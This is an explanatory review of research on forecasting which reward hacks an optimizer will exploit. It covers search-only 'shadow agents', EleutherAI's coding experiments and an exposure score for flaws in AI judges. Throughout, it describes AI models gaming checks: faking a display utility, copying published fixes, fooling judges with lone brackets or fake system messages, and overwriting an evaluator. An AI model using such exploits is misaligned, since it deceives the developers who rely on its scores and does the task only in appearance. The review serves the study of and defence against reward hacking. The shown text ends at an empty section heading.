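# Forecasting what optimizers will exploit by running agents that search but do not act

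## What a search-only agent is and how its forecasts can be scored

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring or the environment instead of by doing the task. AI systems do it in training and in tests, and people do something similar when they search hard for gains under fixed rules. Attackers find bugs in software, for example, and traders find loopholes in the rules of an exchange. Designers often learn of a flaw only after somebody has used it. They might learn earlier if a second agent of similar ability looked for flaws first and reported them without using them. Finding out how well such a search forecasts later exploitation requires testing.

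In one task, an AI coding agent has to prepare a server that takes browser screenshots at three screen sizes. The agent must install a virtual display, and an automatic check then runs a standard utility that lists the available sizes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for shortcuts, and the agents found three: replacing the utility with a script that printed the three sizes, installing empty packages under the right names, and starting a dummy process that looked like a display server. All three passed the check without producing a working display.

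The agent in this example is an optimizer, which is any system or person that searches for actions that score well on some measure. The automatic check is a verifier, the program or model that determines whether an answer earns reward. A verifier that is a language model is called a judge. The fake utility is an exploit, a way to get reward, access or profit from a system without doing what its designers intended.

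Agents also do this when nobody asks them to. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, agents had to repair old versions of public software, and some of them downloaded a newer release and copied the published fix. It can be hard to tell an exploit from a clever answer. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, counts hard-coded test answers as cheating but acknowledges that precomputing answers for recognisable inputs may be a fair optimisation. Contradictory tests, such as those in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), remove this doubt because they require two different outputs for the same input, so no honest program can pass them all.

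Reinforcement learning can turn an exploit that a model finds by luck into a habit. The model produces several answers to a prompt, the verifier scores them, the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and the basic signal for an attempt was its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose 15 honest attempts fail a hard task and one attempt passes through an exploit. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 1/16, so the signal is +15/16 for the exploit and −1/16 for each honest failure. A real solution in the exploit's place would also get +15/16. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero on identical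 tasks. This is only one pair of models, but the difference is in the direction the arithmetic suggests.

### The shadow agent and its three conditions

A shadow agent searches for exploits that an optimizer could use and reports them without using them on the real system. The term is not established. Published work uses the terms "hack agent", "hacker", "red team" and "best response". The evidence comes from AI training, software security, finance and game theory, fields that rarely cite one another.

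The "hack agent" in *MiMo-V2.6* comes close to the definition. Before training began, Xiaomi's researchers ran it in the prepared coding environments and gave it examples of earlier cheats, such as recovering a solution from leftover cached files. It checked for those cheats and found many new ones that the team had not seen in training and that their cleanup did not cover. The team fixed what it found and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. Confirmed hacks then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. It is hard to attribute this low rate to the search alone, because a grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero during the run.

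A shadow agent's list can work as a forecast only if the agent matches the optimizer's capability, has the same opportunities, and does not act on the real system.

Capability here covers skill, tools, information and search budget. A searcher that lacks enough of these will report that a system has no exploits when it does. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe an example from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that researchers use to train agents. One task asks the agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent trained using a language model's judgments of progress succeeded 40% of the time while still on the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the reward check counted as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit on the same task,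 so a search using any of them would have missed it.

Search budget matters as much as skill. A training step in *MiMo-V2.6* holds about 25,000 attempts. An exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts has roughly a 92% chance of appearing in that step, while the same model would have a 1% chance of finding it in 100 attempts.

Extra information can make up for some lack of skill. Zhong and colleagues let their searcher read the verifier's code, which the agents under test could not see. On one task from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, 49 attempts without that access missed an exploit that searchers with access found twice. Patches built this way with Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0% on KernelBench. On Terminal Bench, where tasks have more built-in checks, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%. Starting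 from the same model matches the searcher to the agent under test more directly. The searcher in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, then trains to raise its score while evading a detector, with a penalty for drifting far from that copy.

The condition about opportunities can fail in two ways, and Dharna and colleagues describe a case of each. In one, researchers trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, but it didn't work in the real game, so a forecast based on it would have been a false alarm. In the other, an evolutionary search over physical circuits was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, but it produced a radio receiver that picked up signals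 from nearby computers. A search on a simulated circuit board would have missed this exploit because the simulation would not have included those signals.

In practice, "not acting" means acting only on a copy, because a suspected exploit is a guess until somebody runs it. In the security tasks of *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, the agent receives a program's source code and a compiled copy, and it has to build an input that crashes the copy. The verifier accepts the input only if the crash has the right type and location. Zhong and colleagues likewise run each attack in an isolated environment. The safety of the search therefore depends on how well the copy is sealed off. Some search agents have attacked real systems.

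A shadow agent is also an optimizer, so whatever scores its findings becomes a target. Dharna and colleagues report that Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, began to fool the model that judged its success. The judge marked safe responses as unsafe, and the search's archive filled with attacks that did not work. Human checks of the judge's verdicts help. In the audit by Zhong and colleagues, a judge marked 75% of 4,848 passing runs as hacks, and the researchers checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false positives.

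### Exploitability in games

Game theorists have a close relative of this idea. A strategy's exploitability is what an opponent who responds to it in the best possible way would gain, compared with what perfect play would have allowed. For one player in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the shortfall is

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where π is the player's strategy, v* is the value that perfect play secures, b(π) is the opponent's best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what the player gets against that response. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play secures 0. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper, so the shortfall is 1. A player who chooses at random with equal chances has a shortfall of 0.

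Working this out doesn't require playing the real opponent. Given a fixed copy of the strategy, finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) approximates the best response with search and reinforcement learning, because the exact calculation has to go through the whole game, and two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points. A learned response can be no better than the best one, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. The tightness of the bound varies. In Leduc poker, a game small enough for an exact answer, the method recovered 93% of the true figure against a trained agent.

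In chess, the learned opponent beat a version of the game-playing program AlphaZero that had trained on 50,000 batches of data, but it found no way to beat versions trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think that it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. If so, the search failed, and the lower bound it produced is little evidence about whether an exploit exists. The same problem applies to any search that stops when it finds nothing, including the one in *MiMo-V2.6*.

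In Go, the method did find an exploit, which depended on how computer Go scores the end of a game. Finding it took longer when AlphaZero had more search time per move, so the effort needed to find an exploit is also informative. Later methods such as *ApproxED* (2023) use learned responses to find strategies that are harder to exploit.

A best response is the worst case, whereas a shadow agent is used to forecast what one particular optimizer will exploit, and that optimizer may never find the worst case.

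### Recall and precision

We can score a search by comparing the exploits it lists with those the optimizer later uses. Recall is the share of the used exploits that the search had listed, and precision is the share of the listed exploits that the optimizer later used. If a search lists 20 exploits and the optimizer later uses 8, including 6 from the list, recall is 6 of 8, or 75%, and precision is 6 of 20, or 30%.

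High recall alone is cheap, because a long enough list catches almost everything. Software security has real numbers on this from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a model that estimates how likely attackers are to try a known flaw within 30 days. EPSS is no shadow agent, since it ranks flaws that others have already published, but its makers score it in the same way and call recall "coverage" and precision "efficiency". Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested its third version on attacks in December 2022:

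| What defenders patch | Coverage (recall) | Efficiency (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| The 3.5% of flaws that EPSS ranks highest | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| About 15%, again by EPSS rank | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Every flaw that needs no account on the target (about 70%) | 88.1% | 5.1% |

The fifth version of EPSS, due out in June 2026, ranks more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version. On this scale, guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

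Recall and precision both depend on how people count exploits. The three fake displays, for example, could count as three exploits or one. Undetected use also distorts both measures. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the sensors behind EPSS detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise. If attackers use an exploit undetected, it looks like a false alarm if it was on the forecast list and doesn't count as a miss if it wasn't.

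Many searches also list exploits without forecasting which ones an optimizer will use. Zhong and colleagues found that 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks could be exploited, but their agents had been told to cheat. The count doesn't show which of those exploits an optimizer would come to use without such instructions. There are some measured forecasts of reward hacking. For example, *SimHack* (2026) predicts before a training run when the hacking will start.

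### What patching does to the score

People who receive a list of predicted exploits tend to patch them, which keeps those predictions from coming true. Suppose the designers in the invented case patch all 20 listed exploits before the optimizer starts, and the optimizer then uses only the two that the search missed. Recall drops from 75% to zero and precision from 30% to zero, even though the search helped prevent six exploits.

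Forecasters in other fields know well that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so make itself wrong. Three economists answered in 1954 that a forecast can in principle still match the outcome it causes, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps.

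A flaw is either patched or not, so a small change in the forecast can abruptly change whether the flaw gets exploited. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example of the same problem, using Covid-19. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few infections and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no probability is correct. It is correct, however, to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. The equivalent for exploits would be a forecast that the optimizer will use a flaw if the flaw is left unpatched.

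How badly patching distorts the score depends on who controls the system. The distortion is smaller for EPSS because it counts every recorded attempt, even against a machine that doesn't have the flaw, and because many flaws stay open. Jacobs and colleagues cite a finding that companies fix a median of only 15.5% of their open flaws each month. By contrast, a laboratory that owns its training environments can fix all of them before the run starts, as Xiaomi's team did, and the run then can't show which of the listed exploits the model would have used.

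Patching one exploit also pushes optimizers towards others. Dharna and colleagues describe agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world without borders, where the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the field, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes through a quirk in the simulated physics. Jacobs and colleagues worry that attackers might similarly turn to flaws with low EPSS scores because defenders neglect them, but know of no evidence that this has happened.

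Conditional forecasts make the question answerable in principle, but each can be scored only if its condition occurs. Once the designers have patched a flaw, nobody sees what the optimizer would have done with it. To find out, somebody has to leave the flaw open on purpose in a run where exploiting it can do no harm.

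## Finding a cheat and using it: EleutherAI's coding experiments

A search by agents told to cheat does not reveal a model's propensity, meaning how often it produces a given behaviour without being asked. *Investigating reward hacking*, a research note from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compares what the same models exploit when asked with what they exploit when not asked.

### Two verifiers for every problem

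The researchers built a library called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own verifier with a planted flaw, and a secure verifier checks the same submissions. The easiest exploits require only a particular comment in the code, while others are fairly hard for the best open coding models. Every problem description also contains a hint, presented as a specification, a log or an error message, so a model can in principle deduce the flaw from what it is given.

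Both verifiers score each submission. A program that passes the exploitable verifier but fails the secure one earns a reward without solving the problem. The reward gap is the average difference between the two scores. If 30 of 100 submissions pass the exploitable verifier and 22 of those also pass the secure one, the gap is 8 percentage points.

Some of those eight programs may be genuine attempts with bugs. A verifier with too few tests will pass a buggy program that the secure verifier then rejects. EleutherAI found that such programs made up many of the apparent hacks in one training run, though later versions of the library produce fewer of them. The smallest model in the study, Qwen 3 4B, did well on the exploit type that relies on too few tests because its genuine attempts often failed on unusual inputs. The gap can also leave out cheats, since a program that both solves the problem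 and triggers the flaw passes both verifiers.

### Equal search results, unequal use

The main experiment used fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples so that it learns to imitate them. The researchers fine-tuned two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, each on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit. They then tested the models on the other 13 types.

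Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in under 5%.

If a forecaster had run each model as a searcher and taken the 35% as how often it would later use a cheat, the forecast would have been about 1.4 times too high for GPT-OSS and at least seven times too high for Qwen. A better search would not have removed this difference, because the two searches did equally well. A shadow agent can therefore match an optimizer's capability and still forecast its behaviour badly. The forecaster also has to observe the optimizer working under an ordinary prompt. One method in the next section multiplies the propensity measured this way by the verifier's false-positive rate.

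The 25% rate is for GPT-OSS after it had trained on several hundred examples of cheating, not for the model as OpenAI released it. The same fine-tuning made Qwen better at unfamiliar exploits only when the prompt asked for them, whereas GPT-OSS used more of them whether or not the prompt asked. The training mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, but there were exceptions, including one type that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could find only after fine-tuning.

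*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowing what an evaluator will accept from acting on it. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed this knowledge when questioned directly. Training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters seemed to strengthen the knowledge, while safety behaviour partly prevented models from acting on it. This suggests that a model has to know about a flaw before it hacks, but that many models that know about the flaw will not exploit it.

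### Why reinforcement learning produced so little hacking

EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning after first trying to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mostly with the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. The researchers tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run the reward gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the gaps came from unintentional bugs.

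The models did hack when the prompt told them to look for hacks, but the researchers rejected that set-up as too unlike ordinary training for coding models. They suspect that Qwen's propensity to hack changes slowly, which would also fit its low rate of unprompted hacking after fine-tuning. This is plausible, because an exploit earns no reward if the model never attempts it, even if the model could find it on request.

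A later model from the same project, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), is Qwen3-8B with further training on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, roughly 3,000 of which described the exploits in djinn. When asked to hack and told how each verifier was flawed, it succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, against 0.9% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Under reinforcement learning, however, it reached near-total exploitation within tens of steps when the training problems were rich in the three exploit types it already favoured, but not when those types were sparse.

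So a 2% success rate in search does not show that a model is safe, because training can amplify a rare success if the model keeps getting opportunities. The documents also changed the choice of exploits less than one might expect. The new model and the ordinary model favoured the same three exploit types in the same order, and the new model did not use the several other kinds that the documents described.

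### Exploits that nobody was looking for

Counting is a poor way to measure a propensity that is still close to zero, since thousands of attempts may contain no exploit at all. In later work EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates indirectly. The researchers enlarged the library to 1,200 problems, fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploit types, and saved copies of the model along the way. To test each copy on other types, they started its reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit and let it continue. They then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself:

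estimated rate = average of E × p(y) / q(y).

Here y is the opening, and E is 1 if an exploit follows and 0 if not. p(y) is the probability that the model under study writes that opening, and q(y) is the probability that the source of the openings writes it. If 10% of the openings lead to an exploit and the model is a thousand times less likely than the source to write each of those openings, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000.

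The estimates were far too low early in training. For the first saved copy of the model, the method gave about 3 in a billion, while plain counting gave about 3 in 10,000. The researchers found that this was because the model often wrote code that happened to pass without intending to cheat. At one early point, the reasoning in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, that share was down to 16.7% of 192 exploits.

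This complicates forecasting with any shadow agent. The agent sets out to find exploits, so it starts with the intention to cheat. An optimizer may first reach an exploit by accident and acquire something like that intention only after training has rewarded the result.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first three saved copies perfectly separated the cases where exploitation later passed 10% from those where it didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that this test was much easier than forecasting within a single reinforcement learning run.

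The comparison between sources of openings is probably the more informative result for choosing a searcher, because a closely related model predicted the optimizer's likely reasoning better than a capable outside model did. The best openings came from another copy of GPT-OSS 20B, trained on exploitative answers without any reasoning. With five-word openings from that copy, the first saved model exploited 4.1% of the time. With openings from the outside model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it exploited 0.5% of the time, and forecasts based on those openings were about as good as a coin toss.

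### Asking a model to label its cheats

Caleb Biddulph, who worked on the problem in the MATS research programme, suggested using the optimizer itself to search for exploits. Before the real training run, developers do a trial run with a prompt that asks the model to look for unintended exploits, label and explain each one, and take advantage of it. Reinforcement learning rewards the cheating as usual, but the labels make the cheating easy to find. The developers search for the labels, check which exploits are real, fix the environment, and continue until nothing new turns up. Then they run the training again with a normal prompt. They could also give the model extra reward for real exploits and penalize it slightly for false ones.

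Inside the test environment, this agent does use the exploits it finds, and training makes it better at using them. It is a shadow agent only because its trial run is separate from the real one. But unlike most other searchers, it can have the same skill, tools and search budget as the model it stands in for.

Biddulph had tested the method in only one environment, where it worked. He expected it to work less well where human ratings set the reward, because developers can't patch a rater's liking for flattery. A commenter raised the more basic problem that a model can learn to flatter without ever reasoning about it, and would then have nothing to label. The accidental exploits in EleutherAI's experiments suggest that the same can happen in coding, where answers are much easier to check.

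The list of labels will also be too long as a forecast, because it includes exploits that the model would not have used without being asked. That matters less if the aim is to repair the environment, since an unnecessary entry then leads only to an unnecessary patch.

A follow-up, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), does not rely on the model to report its own hacks. Biddulph and Carroll left the model's weights alone and used a program that rewrites the model's instructions to raise its reward. In environments with exploitable rewards, the rewritten instructions described the hacking strategies in highly readable language. The optimizer adopted these strategies because they raised the reward, so they are closer to a record of what it used than to a list written on request. A model trained in the usual way might not settle on the same strategies.

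### How wording changes what an agent looks for

If asking for exploits changes a model's behaviour this much, milder wording might change it too. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) gave coding agents simple programming tasks in sealed containers, each with a planted way to make the test program report full marks. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules, and the prompts differed in only one other sentence.

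The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported 10,000 trials on seven models. Mouzouni has since retitled it *Invitations to Search* and scaled back its claims. The current version has 4,968 valid trials out of 7,400 attempted, covering 36 sentences and four models. Of the 144 comparisons with the baseline prompt, two remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, chance alone would produce about seven significant results.

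In the first version, the largest effects came from prompt wording that made finding something hidden part of the task. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to exploit the planted flaw in 0–2% of trials at baseline, 38–40% when the prompt presented the task as a puzzle, and 32–34% when it presented the task as a hacking competition. GPT-4.1 never did so under any wording. Bonuses, threats of dismissal, deadlines and assurances that nothing would persist raised Claude's rate to 2% at most. But each of those tests had only about 50 trials, giving it less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true rate of 5%, and reinforcement learning can amplify rates well below 5%.

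The study's detector counted any command or file access that mentioned a keyword tied to the planted flaw, so an agent that inspected the flaw and left it alone could count the same as one that used it. Mouzouni now describes the outcome as seeking a backdoor. The rates therefore mostly reflect finding the flaw rather than using it, and they suggest that a search prompt's exact wording can change how much an agent finds.

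The effect of the wording also depends on the flaw. In the first version, Claude tried to exploit the easiest of three planted flaws in 12% of baseline trials, 68% under the puzzle wording and 80% under the competition wording. For the hardest flaw, the figures were 0%, 2% and 4%. A forecaster who used the easiest flaw to work out how much to discount a search made under the puzzle wording would have no reason to expect the same discount to fit the hardest.

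## Predicting which flaw in an AI judge will be exploited first

Developers often use a language model as the judge when no simple rule can check an answer. The judge compares the answer with a reference and accepts or rejects it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time.

A developer can't tell from a list of a judge's blind spots which of them a model in training will exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using each of two related judges as a backup to a rule-based check. One judge was a small DeepSeek model, and the other was a copy they had fine-tuned to judge more accurately. In tests, the original accepted empty symbols as correct answers 24% of the time and the copy 30%. In training,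 the model exploited only the copy. After about 450 iterations, the model's reward surged while its real accuracy fell, because it had begun to answer with single symbols or long strings of gibberish. Huang and colleagues suspected that their model wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. A forecast should therefore combine the model's propensity to produce a given kind of wrong answer with the judge's false-positive rate, the share of those answers that the judge accepts.

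### How GRPO rewards an exploit

The experiment used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. Like the training described earlier, it compares the rewards, here 1 or 0, of several answers to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the standard formula. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

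A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is an answer's reward and A is its advantage. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six out of eight, each of the six gets about 0.5. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

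### The exposure score

For each pattern of cheating, Lyu and colleagues calculate

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate,

where N is the number of answers in a training step. The result is the expected number of rewards per step for that pattern at the start of training.

Suppose a training step contains 256 answers. A pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of the time earns an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 5.12 rewards per step. One that the model produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only 0.69. Training therefore rewards the first pattern about seven times as often, although someone who tested the judge alone would worry more about the second.

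Both factors take little compute to measure. To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers gave each judge a fixed example of every pattern as the answer to 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the model before reinforcement learning, about 5% of the number it would produce in a full run.

### A test with planted habits

The model being trained was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, and the problems had whole-number answers. The researchers studied 14 patterns from earlier published work, including a lone bracket, gibberish, a bare claim that the answer is correct, a fake system message, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually correct but did not affect the reward.

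The model almost never produced these patterns by itself. They made up 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted every one of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to produce them more often, using 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages were rotated across three versions of the model so that every pattern had each percentage once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three versions while the model's propensity to produce it changed, which let the researchers separate the two factors.

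The researchers used seven judges, three of which they held back to test whether the method would work on judges not used to develop it. The 36 main runs consisted of 24 core runs, nine runs with the held-back judges, and three control runs without planted patterns. Each run had 300 steps, and each step had 32 problems with eight answers each. They recorded every exposure score before training.

Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong, followed the pattern, and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. The first of those two tests was the onset.

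### Which pattern came first

The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither.

The runs also reproduced the difference between Huang and colleagues' two judges. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. In the main runs, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern was 1.92. The original judge's highest exposure passed that level only in the run where the model exploited it. These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that the earlier model was too weak, since a weak model may be one that rarely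 produces the exploit.

To test whether exposure also predicts which patterns a model will exploit at all, the researchers used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the core runs, the results were:

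| Score used for the forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy, with less accurate judges ranked as riskier | 0.379 |

Exposure does only slightly better than the false-positive rate on this measure, because both make it easy to rule out the many patterns that the judge almost never accepts. Its advantage comes from patterns that the judge often accepted but the model rarely produced.

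A forecaster can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, so recall and precision matter too. The nine runs with held-back judges allow a rough calculation of both. Suppose a forecaster names the top pattern in each of these runs if its exposure reaches 1.92, the level taken from the core runs. Five of its six forecasts would be correct, a precision of 83%. The model exploited no other pattern in these runs, so recall would be 100%. Both figures are based on very few cases.

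The planted patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more contamination than a developer would normally expect. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six. There were two runs for each pair, and the table gives the first of each:

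| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness without working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone bracket | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness without working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
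| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

Exposure also roughly predicts when onset will occur. In the main runs, patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, so those with higher exposure tended to reach it sooner. The curve that the researchers fitted to these runs puts onset around step 52 for an exposure of 5.12, and around step 412, well after the runs ended, for an exposure of 0.69. The six two-pattern runs reached onset earlier than the curve's central estimate, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but all within the range recorded beforehand. SimHack, the forecasting method mentioned earlier, focuses on this timing.

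### Why the model cheated only on hard problems

Half of the core runs used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The model never exploited a pattern on the easy problems, even when exposure was as high as 9.4.

Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the cheating answers on both hard and easy problems. But other answers earned a reward less often on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, compared with nearly two-thirds of all answers to easy ones. Because GRPO compares answers to the same problem, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

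Rejected exploits matter too. Take the invented pattern that the judge accepts half the time. On hard problems it does better than the average answer, so training makes it more common. On easy problems it does worse than the average answer, so training makes it rarer, however often the model produces it at first. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that includes this comparison:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

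where q is the share of the starting model's answers that the judge accepts. It raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. This was a secondary analysis, but it is probably the better score for a developer whose problems vary in difficulty.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Evidence from coding also links hacking to difficulty. *CATCH* (2026) is a testbed for reward hacking in coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges there. Gupta and Joshi describe another coding experiment, in which a model could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it gave up for a while, then returned to hacking most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

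### Why another pattern sometimes took over

In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of the run. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

The reason is again that each answer is compared with the others in its group. At first, most answers to hard problems fail, so almost any exploit beats the average, and the exploit that collects rewards fastest spreads. Once it fills most of the group, the average reward rises towards that exploit's own acceptance rate. In the run with the lone bracket, the judge accepted the bracket 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so when nearly every answer was a bracket, "Thought process:" tended to score above the average.

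A more acceptable pattern can take over only if the model still produces it. In one run, the model had already stopped producing that pattern, and the first pattern stayed in place.

Six runs across the whole study had a second onset, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. This makes the false-positive rate a poor guide to which exploit comes first, though it may be a better guide to which one remains at the end. A developer who plans to stop at the first sign of cheating needs the exposure ranking, and one who might not notice cheating for hundreds of steps should also look at the patterns the judge accepts most.

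### What happened when the researchers blocked a pattern

Patching a flaw usually hides what the model would have done with it, but Lyu and colleagues could see what happened both with and without a patch. They repeated four of the core runs with an added rule that rejected one pattern, keeping the same judge and the same starting model, or a close reconstruction of it. They recorded new predictions before training.

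Two of the runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model still exploited the same pattern first as in the original runs, so the patch had closed a flaw that the model wasn't about to exploit. The other two runs blocked the pattern that the model had originally exploited first. The model switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

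Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. The wrong prediction came after the researchers had blocked the original first choice. Exposure predicted that the model would exploit the fake system message, but the judge accepted that pattern on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting model's answers in general. The pattern didn't spread, and the model instead exploited the one that ranked third by exposure.

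Patching delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, though four runs are a small sample. To prevent exploitation, a developer would have to keep patching patterns on the list until none of the rest had a dangerous exposure. Broader repairs may be more practical. The judge xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, and the model never exploited it. Huang and colleagues had similar success with a larger version of xVerify, whose rewards stayed close to the true ones throughout training.

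Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits also helps, but other exploits can still work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which it prevented all eight training collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found short strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates societies closing loopholes one after another and explains why narrow patches fail. Many of the patches addressed an exploit's visible wording but not its mechanism, and exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself.

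Under the exposure formula, another option may be to lower the model's propensity to cheat instead of repairing the judge. Xiaomi's team did something like this in *MiMo-V2.6*. After seeing the model cheat in early experiments, the team turned those cases into training examples and added them to an earlier stage of training to make cheating less likely.

### Testing the verifier without the model

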